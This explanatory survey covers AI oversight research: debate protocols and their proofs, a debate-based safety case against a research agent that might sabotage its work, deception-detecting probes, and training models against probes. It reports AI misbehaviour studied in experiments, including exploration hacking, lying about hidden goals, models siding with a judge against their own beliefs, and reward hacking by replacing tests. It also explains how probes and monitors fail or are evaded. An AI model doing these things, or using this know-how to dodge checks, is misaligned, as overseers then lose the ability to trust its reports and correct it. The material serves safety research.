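The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, and they ran a small one with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. When it saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, and the honest program beat every possible false label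 on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The lying program could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater arguing in words can make things up.

### Why one prover isn't enough

Debate grew out of *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier should accept an honest proof of a true claim, and should almost never accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

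Irving and colleagues proved that debate can also handle every problem in PSPACE. Shamir's method needs only one prover, but it requires the exact code of the computation that the verifier wants to check. When people judge a contract, part of the "computation" is human judgment, and nobody has the code for that, so the verifier can only ask a person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that include questions to a black box of this kind. Debate still works in these cases because the second debater looks for the error.

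In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think debate's requirements are too demanding, since the two systems must be equally capable and one of them must be truthful, which they find especially hard to guarantee. They show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. If the result would stay the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, a cheating prover would have to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and about 300 random spot checks would probably expose that, much as with the conference schedule. The rest of the method confirms that the prover combined the answers correctly.

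Many tasks aren't robust, meaning that a small detail can change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma in a contract or a law. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't help when the outcome depends on one comma.

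### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with people as both debaters and judges. They had found rules against several dishonest tactics, such as using a word in one sense early on and in another sense later. For debates between AI systems, they proposed saving a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. But they had no answer to *obfuscated arguments*, their term for arguments that both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the mistake.

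Their simplest example is about whether a 617-digit number is prime. A quick calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, every odd prime n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Since 15 doesn't divide 2¹⁴ − 1, which is 16,383, it can't be prime. This calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Better tests based on the same idea work for enormous numbers.

Suppose such a test shows that the 617-digit number isn't prime, but Alice says it is, and neither system can find a factor of a number this size. Alice splits her claim into two, that the number has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which one to pick at every stage. He has to guess, and the debate almost certainly ends with a true claim that some particular number isn't a factor. The earlier argument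 that honesty wins depends on Bob being able to find the false half, and here he knows only that there is one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they were using, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To build one, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, has about even odds of being true if their answer is wrong, and would support their answer if people accepted it. After many rounds of this, a debater with a wrong answer has many plausible subclaims, several of which are false, and doesn't know which ones.

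Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments, one of which had about 30 statements with less than half of it worked out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the debater defending it says that it probably contains no mistake, and the opponent says that it probably contains one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

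They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a mistake in it. A random search would work if the argument is fairly short, or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its parts are wrong. They doubted that most important decisions have arguments like that. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

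### Writing the whole argument down

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first posted in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up the splitting. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob goes through all of it and points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

The name means that the protocol limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, arguing honestly takes on the order of T log T steps, or about 20 million when T is a million. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended it to human judges whose answers vary at random, and they formalized one of their main theorems in Lean.

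However, someone has to produce the full argument. An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that it can check but people can't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be too long for the system ever to write out. Splitting was attractive because the debaters would only have to write down the one path they disagreed about.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

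Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025, went back to splitting but no longer required Bob to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
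4. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice scores points if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named, and she scores more the further off it is. Before the last round, no human verdict is available to compare his probabilities with, so the score depends on whether the probabilities he gives to the parts of a claim are consistent with the one he gave to the claim itself.

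Suppose Alice presents an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims. One is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the mistake among another 100 subclaims in the next round, he is off by about a hundredth of a point. She gains almost nothing, because she would have to know where he is wrong to score well.

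Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from profiting by wrong answers and takes only moderately more computation than hers. The result holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a particular one. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists without giving a practical way to find it. Its construction needs the true answers, which nobody has, so developers have to hope that ordinary training finds a strategy as good. In addition, the theorem's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, reaching about a billion for ten subclaims.

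### Stable and unstable arguments

The same rules can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion needs all 100 of her subclaims to be true, and they are. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false but that he can't tell which. He gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can't show that he is off by more than one percentage point on any subclaim. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities to an obfuscated argument.

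Honest provers therefore need arguments that depend less heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *stability* and measure it with a number ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, for any small probability ε, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the argument's conclusion has at most a probability ρ times ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

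For example, Alice might argue that a drug works because more than half of 90 published studies support it. How stable this is depends on how many studies she says are on her side:

| Alice's claim | Fewest false subclaims that would overturn it | As a share of the subclaims she relies on | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of the 90 studies support the drug | 15 | 15 in 60, or 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 46 of the 90 studies support the drug | 1 | 1 in 46 | 46 |
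| All 90 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1 in 90 | 90 |

In the first row, Bob must claim that at least a quarter of the 60 studies are wrong to cast full doubt on the conclusion. If the studies are sound, he has to be off by 25 points on at least one of them, and Alice can pick that one. In the last row, he only needs to be off by about one point on each.

If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting some true claims is safer than accepting false ones, and the check doesn't start doing the latter. They also think it is reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on exact agreement among many uncertain judgments. Arguments in science and law are plausibly stable because many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Mathematical proofs are about as unstable as an argument can be,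 so the researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest.

People still have to get the rules right. The paper's first version defined stability slightly differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### A protocol based on sensitivity

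In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then checks how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until they reach one that a person can judge.

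If Alice falsely says that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug, at least 15 of those 60 subclaims must be false. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, even if he knows nothing about medicine. When some subclaims matter more than others, he picks those more often, using a standard calculation to set the odds. He needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which of them are true.

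Over d rounds, a lie loses with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. If each split has 90 subclaims, the full argument ends in about 5.9 billion of them, so this is much better than checking one of those at random. But the judge would still have to decide about 3,100 debates to have a 95% chance of catching a lie about a single question.

The protocol does not improve the guarantee for the prime-counting debate. Each split has two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2. Twenty rounds give a guarantee of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, the same as when Bob tossed a coin.

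The new guarantee holds in the worst case, not just on average over many questions, as long as the person is right about the last subclaim and about how the subclaims combine. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. An honest Alice must still know the answer to every subclaim in her argument.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. For an argument that is no more stable than ρ at any split, the number of human judgments has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ. To handle unstable arguments, they suggest using Bob's own ability to solve the problem, or finding a way to treat human judgment as more than a black box.

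### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. It trains the agent through debate beforehand and keeps doing so while the agent is in use. The safety case makes four main claims:

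1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

None of these has been fully established. The biggest gap in the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain winning moves so that training won't reinforce them. Bob might know a decisive objection to Alice's argument and never raise it, and the judge would see nothing wrong. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for detecting this but say they don't know how to rule it out. A complete solution may be almost as hard as making the system honest, because developers would have to get the system to reveal anything it knows that they could verify, such as a password it would never produce by trial and error.

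The mathematics helps with the second claim. A good debate protocol is supposed to reach the same result as people would if they judged every branch of every possible debate about a question, but with far less work. Buhl and colleagues were counting on prover-estimator debate to do this, and Li and colleagues have since provided a stronger theorem for stable arguments. But nobody has shown that the questions an AI researcher deals with have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for that evidence blank.

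Even a perfect protocol would show only what this imaginary exercise would conclude, and that conclusion might be false. Some truths rest on experience with many examples and don't break down into steps. A debater might get a false claim accepted by using the same term differently in different branches, which a judge who sees only the final subclaims wouldn't notice. The judges may also share a bias. Because their time is expensive, a model would imitate them in most debates, and it might do so badly.

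The third claim relies on frequent retraining, which corrects errors only after they happen. That is acceptable only where a few bad actions do little harm, so the sketch doesn't cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single bad action.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes and how many sabotage would require. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, there will be about 10 bad ones. This is reassuring if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes 5. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every bad action is as harmful as it could be. They still need a reliable estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and that number may fall as training makes the agent more capable. They call the argument "not that strong with current techniques".

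### Experiments with human and AI judges

All the theorems assume that the judge gets the last subclaim right. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge had never studied. The debaters would narrow their disagreement to a single inference, and the judge might be able to tell whether it was valid without knowing what the terms meant. But the researchers also worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion.

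Buhl and colleagues report that most earlier experiments found that debate helped judges. The exceptions had fewer rounds, or judges who knew nearly as much as the debaters. Most experiments used the same set of reading-comprehension questions, and the debates involved little splitting. The experiments therefore tested whether people can judge a debate, but barely tested debates over arguments too long to read.

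*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), from October, compared judges' answers before and after a debate. It also tested *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and nobody replies. These are the results for human judges:

| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
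| A debate, tested on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the method had no effect. The first result is therefore decent evidence that debate helped, though the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. They had also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. The second result's p-value of 1.0 gives no support for the paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. Weaker AI models didn't correct their judgments in the same way, which matters because developers would want models to judge most of the debates.

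Other experiments had results more favorable to AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a weaker model can give a stronger one more accurate rewards after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer. The critic acted more like a verifier than an advocate for the other side, and the consultant never had to defend an answer it thought was false. Requiring that would have given debate an unfair advantage.

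*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.) The judge saw an answer alone, an answer with a critique, or an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. When the judge was deliberately weakened, each extra turn made its verdicts more reliable over the course of training and the trained model more accurate. The weakened judge with a rebuttal did nearly as well as the normal judge without one. But a judge's reliability could fall during training, and how fast it fell seemed to matter more than how reliable the judge was at the start.

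*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favor, even when they believed the opposite. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which debate needs in order to work. But in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. The second speaker also had a significant advantage.

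The most worrying result is that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study that found this in all four games it tested: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for back doors in code, and a war game. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, debate had the highest success rate.

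## Probes that read a model's internal numbers

In a debate, the judge sees only what the two systems write. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a model's activations and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a request is part of a cyberattack or whether an answer is a lie. If probes work, an overseer could catch a model lying even when nothing in its text reveals the lie. Probes also add little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

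### How to build a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) started with 306 true statements to build a probe for deception in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They ran each statement through the language model Llama 3.1 8B twice, telling the model in one run that it was an honest assistant and in the other that it was a deceptive one. Both times, a user asked for a fact, and the reply began with the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but stopped before it became true or false. The researchers recorded the activations only for these shared words, so any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction.

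The steps are much the same for any simple probe:

1. Collect examples that have the property and examples that don't, and label them.
2. Run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers x, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B.
3. Find a list of weights w, one for each entry, and an offset b, so that w·x + b tends to be high for examples with the property and low for the others. (To compute w·x, multiply each entry by its weight and add up the results.)
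4. Choose a threshold, and flag any new input that scores above it.

The third step usually uses logistic regression, which converts each score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels are as probable as possible. Suppose x had only three entries, and fitting gave w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. An input with x = (2, −1, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, a probability of 73%. With a score threshold of 0, the probe would flag it.

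Anyone can print the 4,096 weights, but they would learn nothing from them. This is a worse position than with Lean, where nobody can read the Riemann proof but people understand the kernel's rules and why they work. The arithmetic of a probe is even simpler than a kernel, yet it gives no reason why these particular weights should pick out deception and not something that happened to accompany it in the examples. (Other methods find directions in the activations without any labels, which leaves people to work out what each one stands for.)

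People therefore decide whether to trust a probe by how well it does on labelled test cases. Researchers usually report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with the property above a random case without it. If a probe for lying gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The AUROC is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC near 0 also separates the cases almost perfectly, but it gives the higher scores to the cases without the property.

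### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed probes that the company now uses on Gemini's public services. Detecting these requests is hard because people who defend computers ask about the same things as people who attack them. For example, a probe should let through a harmless request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the examples, so the specification is in effect their judgment of which requests are attacks.

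A company could have a second language model read every request, but that might double the cost of running the service. In Kramár and colleagues' comparison, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million text fragments, so someone can hide a harmful request in a large amount of ordinary code. Training on prompts that long was 22 times more expensive, so the researchers wanted probes that could be trained on short texts and still work on long ones. The simplest kind, which scores each fragment separately and averages the results, missed 14% of the short attacks but 99% of the long ones.

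Suppose a probe averages its scores across all the fragments of a prompt. The 100 fragments of a harmful request score 5 each, and harmless fragments score −1. If the prompt also contains 100 harmless fragments, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 fragments, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Using the highest score in the text instead of the average avoids this problem but risks false alarms, because a few of a million harmless fragments are likely to get high scores by accident. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose for further testing a probe that takes a weighted average over every ten consecutive fragments and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the alternatives and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading and classifying each prompt.

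| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over a conversation missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| A probe using the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| The chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Anyone who knew that the probe averaged its scores could easily have predicted its failure on long prompts, even though nobody can interpret its weights. An overseer can understand how a checker combines its scores without being able to interpret the rest of it, and here that knowledge mattered more than the result on short attacks.

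The researchers also combined the chosen probe with a language model. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. For scores in between, the language model reads the request and decides. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it isn't certain which method is best.

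The ranking also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the company doesn't want to turn away ordinary users. The right weighting is a judgment about what the check is for, so it can't be determined by testing. Determined attackers remain a problem for both probes and language models.

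### Probes for deception

An expert can usually tell from the text whether a request is an attack. Lies are harder to identify this way because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another, depending on the information each model has. A probe that could distinguish lies from honest statements would let overseers detect lies they can't identify by reading.

Early results were encouraging. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on quite different cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

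In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio used the same method on a smaller model. Three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on statements held back from training. On a set of role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, their best probe reached only 0.706, compared with 0.964 on the same set in the 2025 study.

The smaller model is one plausible explanation, but the type of test also seems to matter. The same probes did well on another unfamiliar set, where the best scored 0.992. In that set, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, and only the instructions before them differ. In the role-play set, the instructions are the same and the answers differ. A probe that had only learned to recognize instructions that set up a deception would do very well on the first kind of test and no better than chance on the second. The score of 0.706 on the role-play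 set suggests that the probe had learned something about lying, but perhaps not much.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why probes do worse on unfamiliar cases in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on examples from each new dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the role-play probe relied on the wrong part of them.

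To find out which parts of the activations the probe should have used, Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into 100 patterns of variation. The patterns that most influenced the role-play probe carried over poorly and seemed to reflect surface features of the stories. They then showed a language model the examples with the highest and lowest values of each pattern, and asked it to describe the pattern and rate whether it would apply elsewhere. A new probe that used only the 19 most promising patterns raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. So a rough idea of what a probe uses can help make it more reliable.

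Looking for one probe that detects every lie may also be a mistake. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes performed. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters most and building a probe for that.

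In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the best case so far that a general probe is possible with enough data. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes on models much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. They also narrowed what the probes should detect to statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes misleading people with carefully chosen true statements. In most of the training examples, something earlier in the transcript contradicts the false statement, so people can label it without guessing what the model believes.

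The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The probes' best AUROC was 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language models reading the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but cost much more to run. These models didn't see the agents' written reasoning, which would probably have helped them. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out, and they generally did better on larger models.

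In another test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only that model was lying. Nobody could have told which one from the text, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908. The researchers also measured how much more likely each model was to answer "No" than "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful. This scored 0.913, so the probe gave no clear advantage over asking on this task.

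One of the eight models secretly steered business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials when the instructions described the user as a business customer, and 2% when they described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal while it is playing its free-service role. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an overseer who tested only the free version would conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

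### The ally-and-rival experiment

All these tests assume that a probe trained on labels for truth measures truth. In September 2026 a small experiment showed how this assumption can fail even with perfect labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game with a secret bit, either 0 or 1. For example, the instructions might state that an access flag is set to 1. A user then asks for the flag's value, claiming to be either an ally or a rival, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes every time, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

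There are four possible cases:

| Who asks | The truth | The answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer trains a probe for the truth using only conversations with allies, because examples of a model behaving well are usually plentiful. In those two rows, the truth and the called-for answer are identical, so training a probe for the called-for answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same weights. The training data therefore cannot show which of the two the probe tracks. The same ambiguity arises in a puzzle about a guarded diamond, where a system may report whether the diamond is still there or only whether the camera shows it.

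The ambiguity matters when a rival asks, because the called-for answer is then the opposite of the truth. If a probe scores a rival case where the truth is 1 above a rival case where it is 0, it ranks the pair correctly for the truth and wrongly for the called-for answer. Scoring them the other way round reverses this, and a tie counts half for each, so the two AUROCs on rival cases always add up to 1.

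Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma 2 9B until it always lied to rivals. At the model's last layer, the probe trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe trained on a mix of ally and rival cases scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they still contained the truth. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

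The ally-trained probe doesn't always follow the called-for answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, and the probes on those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Good results on allies don't show whether a probe will follow the truth or the called-for answer with rivals. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same rival cases, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

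The experiment has several limits. The mixed training set was about twice as large and included rival cases labelled with the truth, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two meanings. The answers were single letters, whereas a real AI agent writes long reports. More importantly, the prompt stated the bit outright, so the successful probe may only have read a copy of the prompt in the activations. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe still found the bit in some models, but none of these models lied reliably, so Jayabahu couldn't repeat the main result.

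A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the lying Gemma model's activations to see if this would make it answer truthfully. At most 2 in 1,000 of its answers became truthful.

The remedy is also hard to apply because it requires labelled examples of the model lying. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no such examples. They can instruct the model to lie, or use lies from other models, but must then assume that a lie told on request looks the same inside the model as one it tells without being told to.

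### False alarms and rare events

Even a probe that measures the right thing can be hard to use if the behavior is rare. Suppose an AI system does a million runs, and 100 of them are bad. A probe catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

The probe raises about 10,100 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred (95) are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take a person nearly 1,700 hours. The flags also come with no explanation, so the reviewer has to find out what, if anything, went wrong.

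A second check can make the flags much more useful. Suppose a language model reviews all the flagged runs, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. About 90 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to review easily. As with running several Lean kernels on one proof, this works only if the two checks rarely make the same mistakes.

A probe's AUROC stays the same whether bad runs are common or rare, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still catch few bad runs when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning purchases and sorting email. The probe's AUROC for detecting false claims in the agents' reports was 0.979. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs.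 At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

Those figures come from only 37 deceptive runs, and the activations came from a separate model that reread the records, not from the agents. The false-alarm rates may also be misleadingly low, because they apply to single turns and runs in this study averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of innocent runs of that length.

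### Training a model against a probe

Developers who have a probe for lying may want to train the model to get low scores on it. Training can lower the score by making the model lie less or by changing the activations that accompany a lie, and developers can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

In the earlier example with three numbers, an input with x = (2, −1, 0.5) scored 1. If training changes the first number from 2 to 1, the score falls to −0.5 and the probe no longer flags the input. The model's answer can stay the same if the rest of the network adjusts. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, and the probe measures only one direction among them, so there are many ways for the score to change while the answer stays the same.

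*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested training models against probes. When the probes stayed fixed, the training loss from them fell to zero, but the models went on giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers updated the probes after every training step, by running the same labelled texts through the changed model and adjusting the probes' weights. In a separate experiment on lying under pressure, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained from scratch could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

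Even then, the models rarely refused harmful requests openly. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were garbled. The probe could push the models away from harmful answers, but it contained no description of a good answer.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a small model that could earn rewards by cheating, for example by replacing the tests that check its code. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for training to exploit. For probes, leaving flagged answers out of the training data was safer than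 penalizing them. When flagged answers were left out, the activations didn't shift to avoid the probe, although some cheating continued. The study used only one model, so larger models may behave differently.

Some people think developers should never train on such signals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, because a model trained this way may learn to evade the tools people need to check it. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, doesn't know whether using the method on leading models would do more good than harm, but thinks it could help a lot and that it would be a mistake not to find out. The results with updated probes support doing the research, but they don't show that the method is safe for a more capable model under stronger training pressure.

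Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished model, which helps but may not be enough. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, the accuracy of three other judges that it had never trained against also dropped sharply. The researchers could measure this because they had built the tasks and knew which answers were cheating. Developers who want to recheck a probe after training also need cases where they know the right answer without relying on the probe.

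## Explanations of a network that only a machine can read

Training a probe to detect lies requires labeled examples of lying, but overseers worry most about the lies nobody has caught. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for safety methods that would still work on far more capable future systems, is trying to build a check that needs only examples of good behavior. The check would rely on an explanation of why a network behaves well in those examples. This explanation would be a mathematical object that nobody would read, perhaps as large as the network itself.

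### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example of the problem is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour if the people in charge follow a given plan. They choose plans for which the predicted footage shows the diamond in place. But a thief could tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens or leave a glass copy, and the footage would look the same.

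A very good predictor would have to account for the theft to predict the footage correctly in such cases, so its activations probably contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC calls the task of getting a model to report information like this *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the predictor's activations and answers "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People watch the footage and label thousands of cases, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. A reporter would do well if it translated the predictor's information about the diamond, but also if it only reported what a person watching the footage would believe.

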